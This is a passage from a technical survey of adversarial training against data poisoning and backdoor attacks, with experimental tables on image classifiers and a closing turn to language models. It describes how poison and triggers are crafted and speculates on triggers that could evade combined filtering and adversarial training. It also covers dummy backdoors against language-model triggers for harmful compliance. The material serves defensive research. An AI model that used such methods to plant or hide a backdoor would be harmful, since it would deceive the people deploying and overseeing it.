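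The defender can run the attacker's optimisation because his version of the problem is easier. The attacker must choose his changes before training starts, and they must work on a network whose weights he has never seen. The defender knows the current weights and only needs poison that works on them, so he can hold them fixed and compute the gradients directly. He doesn't need to know the attacker's real target, because any image in the batch can serve as the target.

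"Correct" here means the label in the dataset, so poison immunity, like ordinary adversarial training, keeps any false label that the attacker has supplied.

### Results against targeted poisoning

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, tested poison immunity on networks trained from scratch. Following Geiping and colleagues' settings, they used gradient matching to make 20 poisoned datasets, each with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by changes of up to 16/255. They trained for 80 epochs instead of 40. The table includes three strengths of poison immunity and their own defence.

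| Defence | Successful attacks | Clean accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.50% | – |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 60% | 92.03% | 2 h 37 min |
| Poison immunity, 0.25 | 15% | 93.27% | 2 h 39 min |
| Poison immunity, 0.5 | 10% | 92.83% | 3 h 41 min |
| Poison immunity, 0.75 | 0% | 91.29% | 4 h 30 min |
| Friendly noise plus random noise | 0% | 91.52% | 37 min |

The strongest version of poison immunity stopped every attack and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Its main drawback was speed, since the defender has to craft new poison for every batch. Friendly noise gave the same protection about seven times faster. Once, early in training, the defender finds the largest change to each image that leaves the network's output almost the same. The defender then adds that change to the image at every step, along with fresh random noise. This disrupts the poison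 because it depends on precise pixel values.

Ordinary adversarial training can work against gradient matching, despite the result in its row of the table. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) tested it with a budget of 4/255 and seven PGD steps, and the same kind of attack succeeded only 2% of the time. But clean accuracy fell to 66.5%, from about 92% without a defence. Liu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 92.03%, which suggests that their training was much milder. The two results show the trade-off between stopping the poison and keeping the network accurate, which Geiping and colleagues set out to improve.

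All these success rates come from small numbers of attacks. In a set of 20, the difference between 10% and 15% is a single attack, and a defence that lets through 14% of attacks on average would still stop all 20 about one time in twenty. An attacker who can choose his target may also succeed more often than an average over random targets suggests, because some test images are much easier to poison than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show this in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, and also show that information from a clean model is enough to identify those images.

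### Attackers who know about the defence

Geiping and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker trains his own network with poison immunity and crafts the poison against it, so that the poison suits the kind of model the victim will have. They report that the defence withstood these attacks.

This is a fair test, but a harder one is possible. The attacker uses a finished, defended network as a stand-in and does not account for the poison the defender will add at each step. An attacker with more computing power could simulate part of the defended training run and choose changes that still work when it ends.

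Hong and colleagues raise a different concern, that the network may become immune only to the attack the defender used to make the poison. They did not test this. They compared their own defence with ordinary adversarial training, which does not depend on a particular poisoning attack, rather than with poison immunity.

In that comparison, ordinary adversarial training failed against Bullseye Polytope, which still succeeded 96% of the time. This attack targets transfer learning, where the victim fine-tunes an already trained network on the poisoned data. It surrounds the target image with poisoned images in the network's internal representation. Hong and colleagues suggest that the poisoned images are already adversarial examples, so adversarial training may add little to them. Another possibility is that most of the network never had adversarial training, because the earlier layers may stay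 unchanged in transfer learning. That would fit the network's clean accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 66.5% to 69.0% for the networks Hong and colleagues trained from scratch with the same budget.

### Patch triggers

To protect against backdoors, poison immunity requires the defender to create a different kind of poison. The defender adds patches to training images and trains the network to keep its predictions unchanged. Geiping and colleagues tested two ways of choosing these patches against an attacker who used a semantic patch, one with recognisable content instead of random pixels. Patches cut from other training images protected the network better than those found by searching for the most damaging patch, a method that barely helped.

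That result looks odd, because adversarial training normally depends on finding the worst change. Random changes had done much less than worst-case ones in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but here random patches did more than worst-case patches.

The size of the search is part of the problem. A 4 × 4 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 841 positions, and a gradient at one position gives little information about the others. Each pixel in the patch can also take any value from 0 to 255. PGD works at a budget of 8/255 because the loss changes fairly smoothly over that short distance, but a few gradient steps explore very little of the full range.

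A better search might still not help much, because a backdoor patch has no special effect on the network until the network has learned it. At the start of training, gradients can't be used to predict that the attacker's patch will become a trigger thousands of steps later. The search finds patches that fool the network in its current state. Those patches may look nothing like the attacker's, and learning to resist them may not protect against the attacker's. Pieces of real photographs are at least the same kind of image as a semantic patch.

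If this is right, patches cut from photographs should protect less well against a trigger made of random pixels. Researchers could test this by running the same defence against a semantic patch and a random patch of equal size and contrast.

Composite adversarial training avoids this search, because it suppresses small patches by shifting pixels slightly instead of guessing what the patch looks like.

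### Augmentation as a cheap version of the same idea

A defender can skip the optimisation in step 3 and make the change with a simple rule. Three common forms of data augmentation then become special cases of poison immunity. Take a training image $x_i$, a second image $x_j$, a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and a mask $M$ that equals 0 inside a random box and 1 elsewhere. Each method adds a change $\Delta$ to $x_i$:

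| Method | Change $\Delta$ | What the image looks like | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | $(1-\lambda)(x_j-x_i)$ | A faded blend of both images | Mixed |
| CutMix | $(1-M)\odot(x_j-x_i)$ | The first image with a piece of the second pasted in | Mixed by area |
| Cutout | $-(1-M)\odot x_i$ | The first image with a black box | Unchanged |

Mixup resembles a crude poisoning attack in which the attacker faintly blends the target image into the poison. CutMix resembles a patch attack and is close to the version of poison immunity that takes patches from other images. The main difference is that poison immunity keeps the original label, while mixup and CutMix combine the labels of both images.

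None of these changes is the worst one for the network. MaxUp comes closer to adversarial training, because it makes several augmented copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j} L(\theta, \tilde{x}_{i,j}, y_i)$$

This is the min-max problem of adversarial training where the perturbation set contains only a few random changes. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum similarly describe augmentation against backdoors as an attempt to minimise a stand-in for the robust loss.

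*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested these methods against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. The attacker altered 1% of the images by up to 16/255. In the adaptive version, the attacker crafted the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's.

| Training | Basic attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Clean accuracy |
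|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

Mixing four images worked very well until the attacker adapted to it. MaxUp held up best, which fits the idea that training on the worst case matters, although the worst case here is only the worst of four. The two strongest methods lowered accuracy by about five and six points, despite the paper's title. The adaptive attack did worse than the basic one against CutMix. Borgnia and colleagues point out that the attacker can't predict where the cut will fall, but the difference was only three attacks with 20 runs.

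### Augmentation against backdoors

CutMix did much better against plain patches. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) stamped a random 4 × 4 patch on images of one CIFAR-10 class, left the labels correct, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

| Training | Whole class patched | One tenth of the class patched |
|---|---|---|
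| No defence | 98.3%, 85.0% | 45.6%, 94.3% |
| Mixup | 99.8%, 85.3% | 23.9%, 94.4% |
| CutMix | 14.1%, 94.2% | 7.0%, 95.1% |

When every image in the class is patched, the undefended network relies on the patch, as in Turner and colleagues' experiment. This explains the low clean accuracy. CutMix often cuts the patch out or in half, so the network has to learn what the objects look like. Mixup only fades the patch, which still predicts the label. The 2020 paper found a weaker effect, with attack success rates of 36% and 23% under CutMix, but those figures are averages of only four runs.

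The good results for CutMix do not extend to every patch attack. The patched images in these experiments had correct labels, and neither method did well against Gao and colleagues' checkerboard attack, in which the patched images were mislabelled.

Mixup is also less effective against newer attacks. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) describes a clean-label backdoor whose patch appears only at test time. The attacker makes faint, optimised changes to 1% of the training images, much as in Gao and colleagues' adaptive attack, but retrains their own network several times while crafting them. This raised the attack success rate to 85.27% under ordinary training, with changes of up to 16/255. Mixup lowered the rate only to 69.75%.

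Ordinary adversarial training did far better against Sleeper Agent. With a budget of 4/255, Hong and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on 6% of images, compared with about 35% without a defence, but clean accuracy was only 69.0%. This supports Gao and colleagues' finding that such hidden-trigger attacks fail under adversarial training. A stronger test would have the attacker craft the changes on an adversarially trained network.

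Other researchers found mixed results in different settings:

- *Self-supervised learning.* Here the network learns from images without labels. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) reports that a version of CutMix brought backdoor success down to a low level at poison rates of 0.5% and 1%.
- *Repairing a finished network.* *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) found that CutMix, cutout and PGD examples all did badly when used in fine-tuning to remove a Blended backdoor. A defender who waits until the network has learned a faint trigger may therefore lose the protection that adversarial training gives from the start.
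- *Pasting the trigger into clean images.* *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) warns that a variant of CutMix that pastes the most influential part of an image can carry a complete trigger into clean images. Its own method blends the two regions instead, to break up the trigger.

### What mixing can guarantee

*DP-InstaHide* also gives a mathematical reason why mixing images might help, based on differential privacy. A random procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes $U$,

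$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in U] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in U]+\delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, changing one training example can hardly change what the network learns. Borgnia and colleagues average $k$ images at a time, then add random noise. They prove a guarantee in which $\varepsilon$ is at least $k$ times smaller than with the noise alone.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker poisons more images. If $\delta$ is zero, changing $r$ examples multiplies the exponent by $r$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 500 poisoned images, the factor is $e^{50}$, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The proof also depends on the added noise, so it does not cover mixup or CutMix alone, and the experiments are better evidence for augmentation than the theorem.

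### Successors

Poison immunity leaves false labels in place. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) addresses this gap with FLORAL, a method in which the simulated attacker flips labels instead of changing images. FLORAL uses a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a small number of influential training examples. In each round, the attacker flips the labels of some of the most influential examples, and the classifier then takes a training step on the relabeled data.

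On a simple two-dimensional dataset with a quarter of the labels flipped, FLORAL finished with 76.8% accuracy. An ordinary neural network reached 64.7% and a PGD-trained one 65.5%, so standard adversarial training gave almost no protection against false labels. On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4%, against 77.2% for the language model RoBERTa. But an ordinary support vector machine reached 85.8%, so most of that gain came from the type of classifier. These attacks used no triggers, so the results do not show whether FLORAL stops a backdoor.

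Hong and colleagues apply their defence before training. They add noise to every training image, then clean the image with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The victim then trains as usual. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 65% to 9%, with a clean accuracy of 86.5%, and stopped Bullseye Polytope with almost no loss of accuracy. Sleeper Agent still worked on 17% of images. The method relies on the poison being faint, so a high-contrast patch could survive it.

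In several later defences, the defender still plants something himself, but it is a backdoor instead of targeted poison. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* describes PDB, in which the defender adds his own backdoor during training to override the attacker's. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds an easy-to-learn side branch to the network. Networks tend to learn backdoors early, as simple shortcuts, so the training steers suspected poison into the branch and leaves the main network to learn from clean images.

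*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The defender implants a backdoor with a trigger he knows, then trains the model to respond normally when that trigger appears. This also weakens the attacker's unknown backdoor, apparently because the two backdoors change the model's internal activity in similar ways. For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, the average changes from the two backdoors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers when the triggers were of the same type, and 0.6 to 0.8 when they were not. The defender does not need to find the attacker's trigger, so he avoids the search that made the optimised patches fail. But he must know what the attacker wants the model to do, because a dummy backdoor with a different purpose may not share the attacker's mechanism.

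## How does adversarial training affect other backdoor defences?

Adversarial training and separate backdoor defences can interfere with each other. Filters that delete poisoned images become less useful, because the few images they miss can be enough to plant a backdoor in an adversarially trained network. It can become easier to reconstruct a trigger from the network, but harder to recognise that an attacker put it there. Defences designed for use with adversarial training give the best results.

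### Filtering the training data

Weng and colleagues tested two filters. Both start with a network trained on the whole dataset, including the poisoned images, and record the activations in a hidden layer for every image labelled with the target class. If the target class is "bird", and the network recognises real birds by their features but poisoned images by the attacker's sticker, the two groups should produce different activations.

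The spectral signatures filter reduces each image's activations to a short summary and removes the images furthest from the class average. Activation clustering sorts the images into two groups by how similar their activations are and removes the suspicious one. After either filter, the developer trains the final network on the remaining images.

Weng and colleagues made the tests somewhat easier for both filters. They assumed that the defender using spectral signatures knew the target class, and for activation clustering they removed whichever group actually contained more poisoned images.

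They compared ordinary training on mislabelled images with stickers to adversarial training on correctly labelled ones. The table shows the share of removed CIFAR-10 images that were poisoned. The last row shows the share expected from deleting random images from the target class when the labels are correct, since 2,500, 500 or 250 of the class's 5,000 images then have stickers.

| Filter and data | 5% poison rate | 1% | 0.5% |
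|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, ordinary training, false labels | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| Spectral signatures, adversarial training, correct labels | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Activation clustering, ordinary training, false labels | 100% | 100% | 5.58% |
| Activation clustering, adversarial training, correct labels | 48.2% | 9.59% | 5.01% |
| Random deletion, correct labels | 50% | 10% | 5% |

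With correct labels and adversarial training, the spectral signatures and activation clustering filters both did about as well as random deletion. At the 5% poison rate, the sticker still worked on 97.1% of images after filtering with spectral signatures and on 97.5% after activation clustering.

On ImageNet, activation clustering cut the sticker's success rate from 65.4% to 11.9%, but it did so by deleting so many clean examples that the network rarely predicted the target class at all. The supplement by Weng and colleagues shows that the network recognised only 8% of clean images from that class, down from 38%.

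These results don't show that adversarial training caused the filters to fail, because the labels changed too. A truck labelled "bird" differs from real birds in its wheels as well as its sticker, so its activations are likely to stand out in any network, whereas a correctly labelled bird with a sticker still has the features of a bird. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to test correct labels with ordinary training and false labels with adversarial training.

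There is better evidence that adversarial training makes the poisoned images a filter misses more harmful. Suppose a filter deletes 2,000 of 2,500 stickered CIFAR-10 images, leaving 500. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, 500 such images were enough to create a reliable backdoor only with adversarial training. The same filter could therefore be adequate for an ordinary network but nearly useless for an adversarially trained one.

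### Reconstructing the trigger

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes a trained network assign images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor. To remove the backdoor, the defender adds that pattern to images with a variety of labels and fine-tunes the network on them, so the network learns that the pattern does not predict any particular class.

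Weng and colleagues found that this repair worked better on adversarially trained networks. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after it.

| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary training, false labels | Adversarial training, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sticker | 100% → 0.1% | 99.9% → 0% |
| CIFAR-10, complex watermark | 99.7% → 39.3% | 92.7% → 1.2% |
| ImageNet, sticker | 98.1% → 2.3% | 65.4% → 1.1% |
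| ImageNet, complex watermark | 96.3% → 39.8% | 49.7% → 4.0% |

The repair removed sticker backdoors from both kinds of network, so the advantage appears only with the watermark. The search recovered a pattern from the adversarially trained network that partly resembled the real watermark. This fits the feature explanation. An ordinary network responds to many faint patterns, and the search can settle on one that has little to do with the trigger. A robust network does not respond to most of these patterns, so the search is less likely to settle on a wrong one.

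The labels differ here too, and the mislabelled watermark produced a stronger backdoor to begin with, especially on ImageNet. Weng and colleagues suggest pairing adversarial training with Neural Cleanse as a quick way to resist both kinds of attack. However, they report only attack success rates for the repaired networks, and the fine-tuning may have reduced clean or robust accuracy.

Soremekun and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse failed at the earlier task of identifying the target class. They used mislabelled images containing a square to plant a backdoor in two CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training. Neural Cleanse gives each class an anomaly index and flags any class that scores above 2. It flagged the target class in the ordinary network. In the adversarially trained network, the target class scored between 0.62 and 1.83 across 14 runs with various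 search budgets and step sizes, and in most runs a harmless class scored higher.

Soremekun and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse looks for small changes that redirect many images, and that adversarial training makes a network resist such changes. Their implementation may also have contributed, because it used PGD on 100 images and measured how far the images moved on average, which may not be the best way to find one small patch that works on every image. All 14 runs examined the same robust network.

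The two results are compatible because a search can recover a useful approximation of the trigger even if its size does not look unusual compared with the patterns for other classes. A defender could then repair the network by training it to unlearn the patterns for every class, without knowing which class the attacker chose.

### A detector for robust networks

Soremekun and colleagues built their own detector, AEGIS, which relies on a property that ordinary networks lack. If someone adjusts an image until an adversarially trained network classifies it as a sneaker with high confidence, the image tends to look like a sneaker to people too. When they did this with a backdoored, adversarially trained network whose target class was "sneaker", some images came to look like sneakers and others acquired the small square that the attacker had used as a trigger.

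AEGIS checks each class for this kind of split:

1. Take 500 random training images and adjust each until the network confidently assigns it to the class.
2. Record the activations in the last hidden layer for these images and for real training images of the class.
3. Reduce the activations to a few dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar points close together.
4. Count the clusters.

A clean class should have two clusters, one of real images and one of adjusted images. A third cluster suggests that the network has learned two different ways to recognise the class.

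Soremekun and colleagues introduced AEGIS in 2020. In the final version of their paper, from 2023, it detected 11 of 12 backdoored robust networks and identified the target class in 10. The one it missed was trained on MNIST with a faint fixed pattern. AEGIS flagged none of the three clean robust networks, but three is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. In the six networks with faint triggers, it also flagged 6 of the 54 untargeted classes.

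AEGIS takes five to nine minutes to check a network. Soremekun and colleagues needed about 25 hours on average for adversarial training, compared with about one hour for ordinary training. They use the long training time to motivate their scenario, in which a developer sends clean data to an outside company for training and wants to check the network that comes back. AEGIS requires clean training images, which a developer who downloaded a poisoned dataset may not have.

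AEGIS did not work on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was tested on, where even the target class had only two clusters. All 12 backdoors came from mislabelled images. If the poisoned images had correct labels, the target class would still contain images with and without the sticker, so the same idea might work. But a robust network might learn both kinds of image as one group because the birds look alike.

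### Filtering first, then training adversarially

The defence that Zhao and Wressnegger proposed in 2024, called A-ABL, turns the difference between patches and faint triggers into a filter. Images with patches are hard to perturb in an ordinary network, so a filter can find them, and adversarial training suppresses the faint triggers that the filter misses. The defence has three stages:

1. *Train normally.* Train a network for 20 epochs on the entire dataset, so that it learns any backdoor.
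2. *Discard the images that are hard to perturb.* Search for a small change to each training image that makes the network reject its label. The budget is 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, with five steps. Compute the loss on each perturbed image, choose the cut-off that best separates high losses from low ones, and delete the images with low losses.
3. *Train adversarially.* Start again with a new network and run standard adversarial training at 8/255 on the remaining images.

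The filter does not have to find every poisoned image, because adversarial training can stop some attacks that it misses. On CIFAR-10, the filter reduced the poison rate of BadNets from 10% to 0.13% while keeping 82% of the dataset. It left the poison rate of Blended at 10.04%, but adversarial training then reduced that attack's success rate to 2.59%.

The input-aware attack shows why the last stage matters even when the filter works. The filter removed all but roughly 130 of the attack's 5,000 poisoned images from CIFAR-10, but ordinary training on the remaining data still produced a backdoor with a 99.93% success rate. Adversarial training on the unfiltered data left the rate at 99.83%. Combining filtering with adversarial training reduced it to 6.88%. This agrees with Zhao and Wressnegger's finding that adversarial training can suppress mislabelled patches when very few remain.

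They compared A-ABL with anti-backdoor learning and three other defences that work during training. DBD learns features without labels before training the classifier. D-ST sorts images by how sensitive they are to transformations. CBD deliberately trains a backdoored network, then trains a second network that avoids relying on the same features. Each cell gives the average and highest attack success rates over seven attacks, then the average clean accuracy, all in per cent.

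| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning | 11.2 / 55.8 / 88.5 | 44.1 / 100 / 92.8 | 14.5 / 100 / 46.4 |
| DBD | 61.1 / 100 / 90.1 | 42.7 / 100 / 92.3 | 99.8 / 100 / 51.3 |
| D-ST | 25.4 / 99.7 / 91.4 | 22.5 / 67.3 / 90.9 | 23.2 / 97.6 / 55.9 |
| CBD | 16.4 / 69.1 / 90.1 | 35.1 / 99.4 / 78.3 | 2.9 / 17.5 / 50.4 |
| Adversarial training alone | 59.2 / 100 / 83.4 | 55.4 / 100 / 89.2 | 58.2 / 99.9 / 41.7 |
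| A-ABL | 3.0 / 6.9 / 82.9 | 1.3 / 3.3 / 88.0 | 1.8 / 5.3 / 41.7 |

The highest success rate is the most useful figure for a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect. For A-ABL, the highest rate on any dataset was 6.88%, while every other defence let at least one attack succeed more than half the time on at least two of the datasets.

Compared with adversarial training alone, A-ABL reduced clean accuracy by about one percentage point or less on average. Robust accuracy was slightly higher on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and 1.7 points lower on GTSRB. Even when GTSRB contained no poison, the filter discarded about half of the images, and clean accuracy fell from 89.27% to 87.43%.

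A developer who does not need resistance to adversarial examples gives up more accuracy by choosing A-ABL. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 5.6 to 8.5 points lower than that of the four other defences. Zhao and Wressnegger also chose the conditions for testing those defences, mostly a 10% poison rate, which suits anti-backdoor learning better than a low one.

A-ABL also worked on CIFAR-10 at lower poison rates and with three other network architectures. It did worst against WaNet at a poison rate of 20%, where the attack succeeded 14.28% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 72.17%. This version of WaNet adds two randomly warped images for each poisoned one, so the attacker altered 60% of the training set.

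The last stage can also improve other filters. On CIFAR-10, WaNet still had a success rate of 99.72% when D-ST was used alone. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran adversarial training on the images that D-ST had classed as clean or suspicious, the success rate fell to 3.65%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 93.09% to 81.12%.

### Could an attacker get past both stages?

Zhao and Wressnegger did not test an attacker who knows how A-ABL works. Such an attacker might try a trigger of intermediate robustness, such as a patch with reduced contrast. If images with the trigger resist changes of 2/255, the filter should remove them. If the filter misses them, the trigger still fails if adversarial training at 8/255 suppresses it. Many intermediate triggers would therefore have to get past two overlapping defences.

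The overlap may not be complete. Suppose the filter's search flips the predictions for only half of the poisoned images. At an initial poison rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, about 2,500 would remain, which might be enough for a moderately strong patch to survive adversarial training. Researchers could test this by varying the contrast of a checkerboard and measuring how many poisoned images pass the filter and how often the final backdoor works.

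Using an ordinary network to filter data for an adversarially trained one may leave a more serious gap. Weng and colleagues, for example, put plain stickers on correctly labelled images. At a low poison rate, an ordinary network hardly learns the sticker, so a bird image with a sticker should be about as easy to perturb as any other bird image. The filter would then keep most of the stickered images, and adversarial training could make the sticker a reliable trigger.

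Zhao and Wressnegger's test of a label-consistent attack does not rule this out, because the attack's added perturbations make an ordinary network rely on the patch, which lets the filter detect it. A plain sticker on 1% of the dataset would be a harder test for A-ABL, even though it is a weaker attack against ordinary training.

### Repairing a backdoored network with adversarial examples

Adversarial examples can also help defenders after an attacker has planted a backdoor. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extends Progressive Backdoor Erasing, a 2023 method by Mu, Niu and colleagues. Both methods build on how backdoored networks respond to adversarial examples. When the researchers perturbed clean images to make a backdoored network misclassify them, without aiming for a particular label, the network assigned more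 than 40% of the results to the backdoor's target class. In a clean network, the wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the other classes.

The perturbed images also produced internal activations close to those of images with the trigger. Niu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor creates an easy route to the target class, which the search for an adversarial example tends to find.

They prove a version of this for a linear classifier with $K$ classes, whose attacker adds a pattern $P$ to $\ell$ training images. Under their assumptions about the perturbation budget and the margin $\tau$ by which the classifier separates clean images, the share of an adversarial perturbation's length that lies along the trigger is at least

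$$\frac{c\,a}{\sqrt{c^2a^2+(a+b)^2}}, \qquad a=\ell\,|P|^2,\quad b=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,K}{e^{\tau}+K},\quad c=\sqrt{2}-1$$

The bound rises with the number of poisoned images and the size of the trigger, but never exceeds about 0.38. That is far above chance, because a random direction among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a share of about 0.02. The bound is still weaker than Niu and colleagues' description of the two as very similar. Their measurements on deep networks are stronger evidence for that description.

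If adversarial examples resemble triggered images, a defender can use them to make a network unlearn a trigger he has never seen. In the simplest version, adversarial fine-tuning, he perturbs images from a small clean dataset to fool the backdoored network, fine-tunes the network on them with their correct labels, and then fine-tunes it on the unperturbed images to recover accuracy. The correct labels are essential because they teach the network to classify an image resembling a truck with a trigger patch as a truck.

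The table gives attack success rates for three of the five attacks that Niu and colleagues tested. The clean data amounted to 5% of the training set, and the ImageNet subset had ten classes.

| Attack and dataset | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 6.53% | 1.09% |
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 11.31% | 0.93% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.50% | 12.80% | 0.46% |
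| BadNets, ImageNet subset | 99.17% | 95.84% | 1.69% |
| Blended, ImageNet subset | 97.90% | 7.49% | 0.71% |
| WaNet, ImageNet subset | 86.06% | 1.29% | 0.48% |

The clearest evidence that the adversarial examples matter comes from BadNets on ImageNet, where ordinary fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning was 93% to 94.4%, almost as high as before. Networks that resist adversarial examples are rarely this accurate, so the final round on unperturbed images may remove much of the robustness that the first round added.

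These results conflict with *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, another 2024 paper, which found that fine-tuning on PGD examples did badly against a Blended backdoor. The amount of clean data, the attack settings or the second round of fine-tuning might explain the difference, but an experiment would have to vary them one at a time to find out which.

Niu and colleagues also designed a longer procedure, Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), for defenders without any clean data. It starts with a sample of the poisoned training set, 10% in their experiments. In each round, the defender repairs the network as before, then looks for images that the original and repaired networks classify differently, since these are probably poisoned. The defender removes these images from the sample and trains the network to unlearn them. Averaging the weights from successive rounds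 makes the network more stable and robust.

After PUD, all five attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded at most 1.44% of the time. In tests with 500 poisoned images, PUD found 499 for BadNets and all 500 for each of Blended and the sinusoidal attack. Robust accuracy also rose over successive rounds, because the procedure becomes ordinary adversarial training once the backdoor is gone.

### What remains after the known trigger stops working

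Most evaluations of a repair measure only whether the original trigger still works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026) argues that this is not enough. It applied fine-tuning, neural attention distillation and BAN, a defence that works on a network's internal features, to backdoored networks. Even when these defences reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, other input changes still produced the attacker's label more than 90% of the time.

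To find those changes, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* compares a network's average internal features for clean images with its average features for the same images plus the trigger. The difference, scaled to length one, is the backdoor direction $d$. A PGD-style search then looks for a small change to each image that increases

$$J(x) = -L(\theta,x,y_t) + \beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle$$

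where $y_t$ is the target label, $\varphi(x)$ stands for the network's internal features, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours the backdoor direction. The first term pushes the network towards the target label, and the second pushes its features the same way that the original trigger did.

The success rate alone is weak evidence that a backdoor remains, because a targeted attack can also fool a clean network, and plain PGD did about as well as the guided search. The researchers therefore also measured how closely the changes followed the backdoor direction. The guided search follows that direction by design, so plain PGD is a more independent test. They found that plain PGD can lead to the same region. A comparison with equally vulnerable networks that never had a backdoor would show how much the attacker still gains from the poisoning.

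These alternative triggers are also less convenient than a sticker. Anyone can put the same sticker on any object, but the search uses the network's gradients to compute a separate change for each image. The alternative triggers therefore matter most when an attacker has a copy of the repaired network.

Adversarial training might block these changes because they are small, but the experiments did not test this. The guided search would also be useful for the defences in this section. Niu and colleagues measured the original trigger after repair, and Zhao and Wressnegger measured it after A-ABL. Researchers could run the search on the final network in each study and compare the result with that for a clean network of similar robustness.

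### Triggers that nobody planted

A network can also have usable triggers without any poisoning. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 of these "natural backdoors" in 56 models downloaded from the internet. (This is a different Tao from the one who proved the theorem on delusive attacks.) A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of validation images to a single class.

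To see whether adversarial training prevents this, Tao and colleagues searched five adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, each with a different $L_2$ budget. They looked for patches and for "feature-space" triggers, which change the style of the whole image. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than a limit based on the triggers real attackers had planted.

At small budgets, the search consistently found valid patches that worked on more than 70% of images. At a budget of 5.0, the patch had to be much larger than the limit, but the network's clean accuracy was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% after ordinary training.

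Style triggers followed a less regular pattern. At a budget of 1.0, the success rate was 20% and clean accuracy was 70.43%. At 3.0, the search found a valid style trigger that worked on 60% of images, so more adversarial robustness did not always mean more resistance to natural backdoors. There was only one network per budget, so the difference could also reflect how well each search went.

Natural backdoors make it harder to interpret the results of tools such as Neural Cleanse. If a scan of a robust network finds a small patch that redirects most images, the patch may come from an attacker or from ordinary regularities in clean data. Scanning several networks trained on trusted data with the same architecture and budget would show how small and effective such patches usually are, and whether the suspicious one is unusual.

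## Do the findings carry over to language models?

Researchers have hardly tested whether adversarial training makes a backdoor in a language model easier or harder to plant. Most experiments instead start with a model that already has a backdoor and test whether adversarial training on clean data removes it. It often does, but in some runs the backdoor became stronger.

Adversarial training that removes a backdoor from a finished model would not necessarily have prevented it. In the main image experiments, the training data contained the trigger. A defender repairing a finished model uses clean data, which has no examples that would strengthen the link between the trigger and the attacker's response.

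### From pixels to embeddings

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 8 out of 255 and leave the picture looking the same, but can't make a similarly small change to a word like "good". The attacker has to swap in a different word, which may change the meaning. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) also points out that tokenisation is not differentiable, so a gradient search like PGD cannot work directly on the text.

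It can work on the numbers inside the model. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer turns those into new numbers, the hidden activations. Both can change by small amounts. In embedding-space adversarial training the search perturbs the embeddings, and in latent adversarial training (LAT) it perturbs the activations of a later layer. If $f$ stands for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for the layers after it, LAT solves

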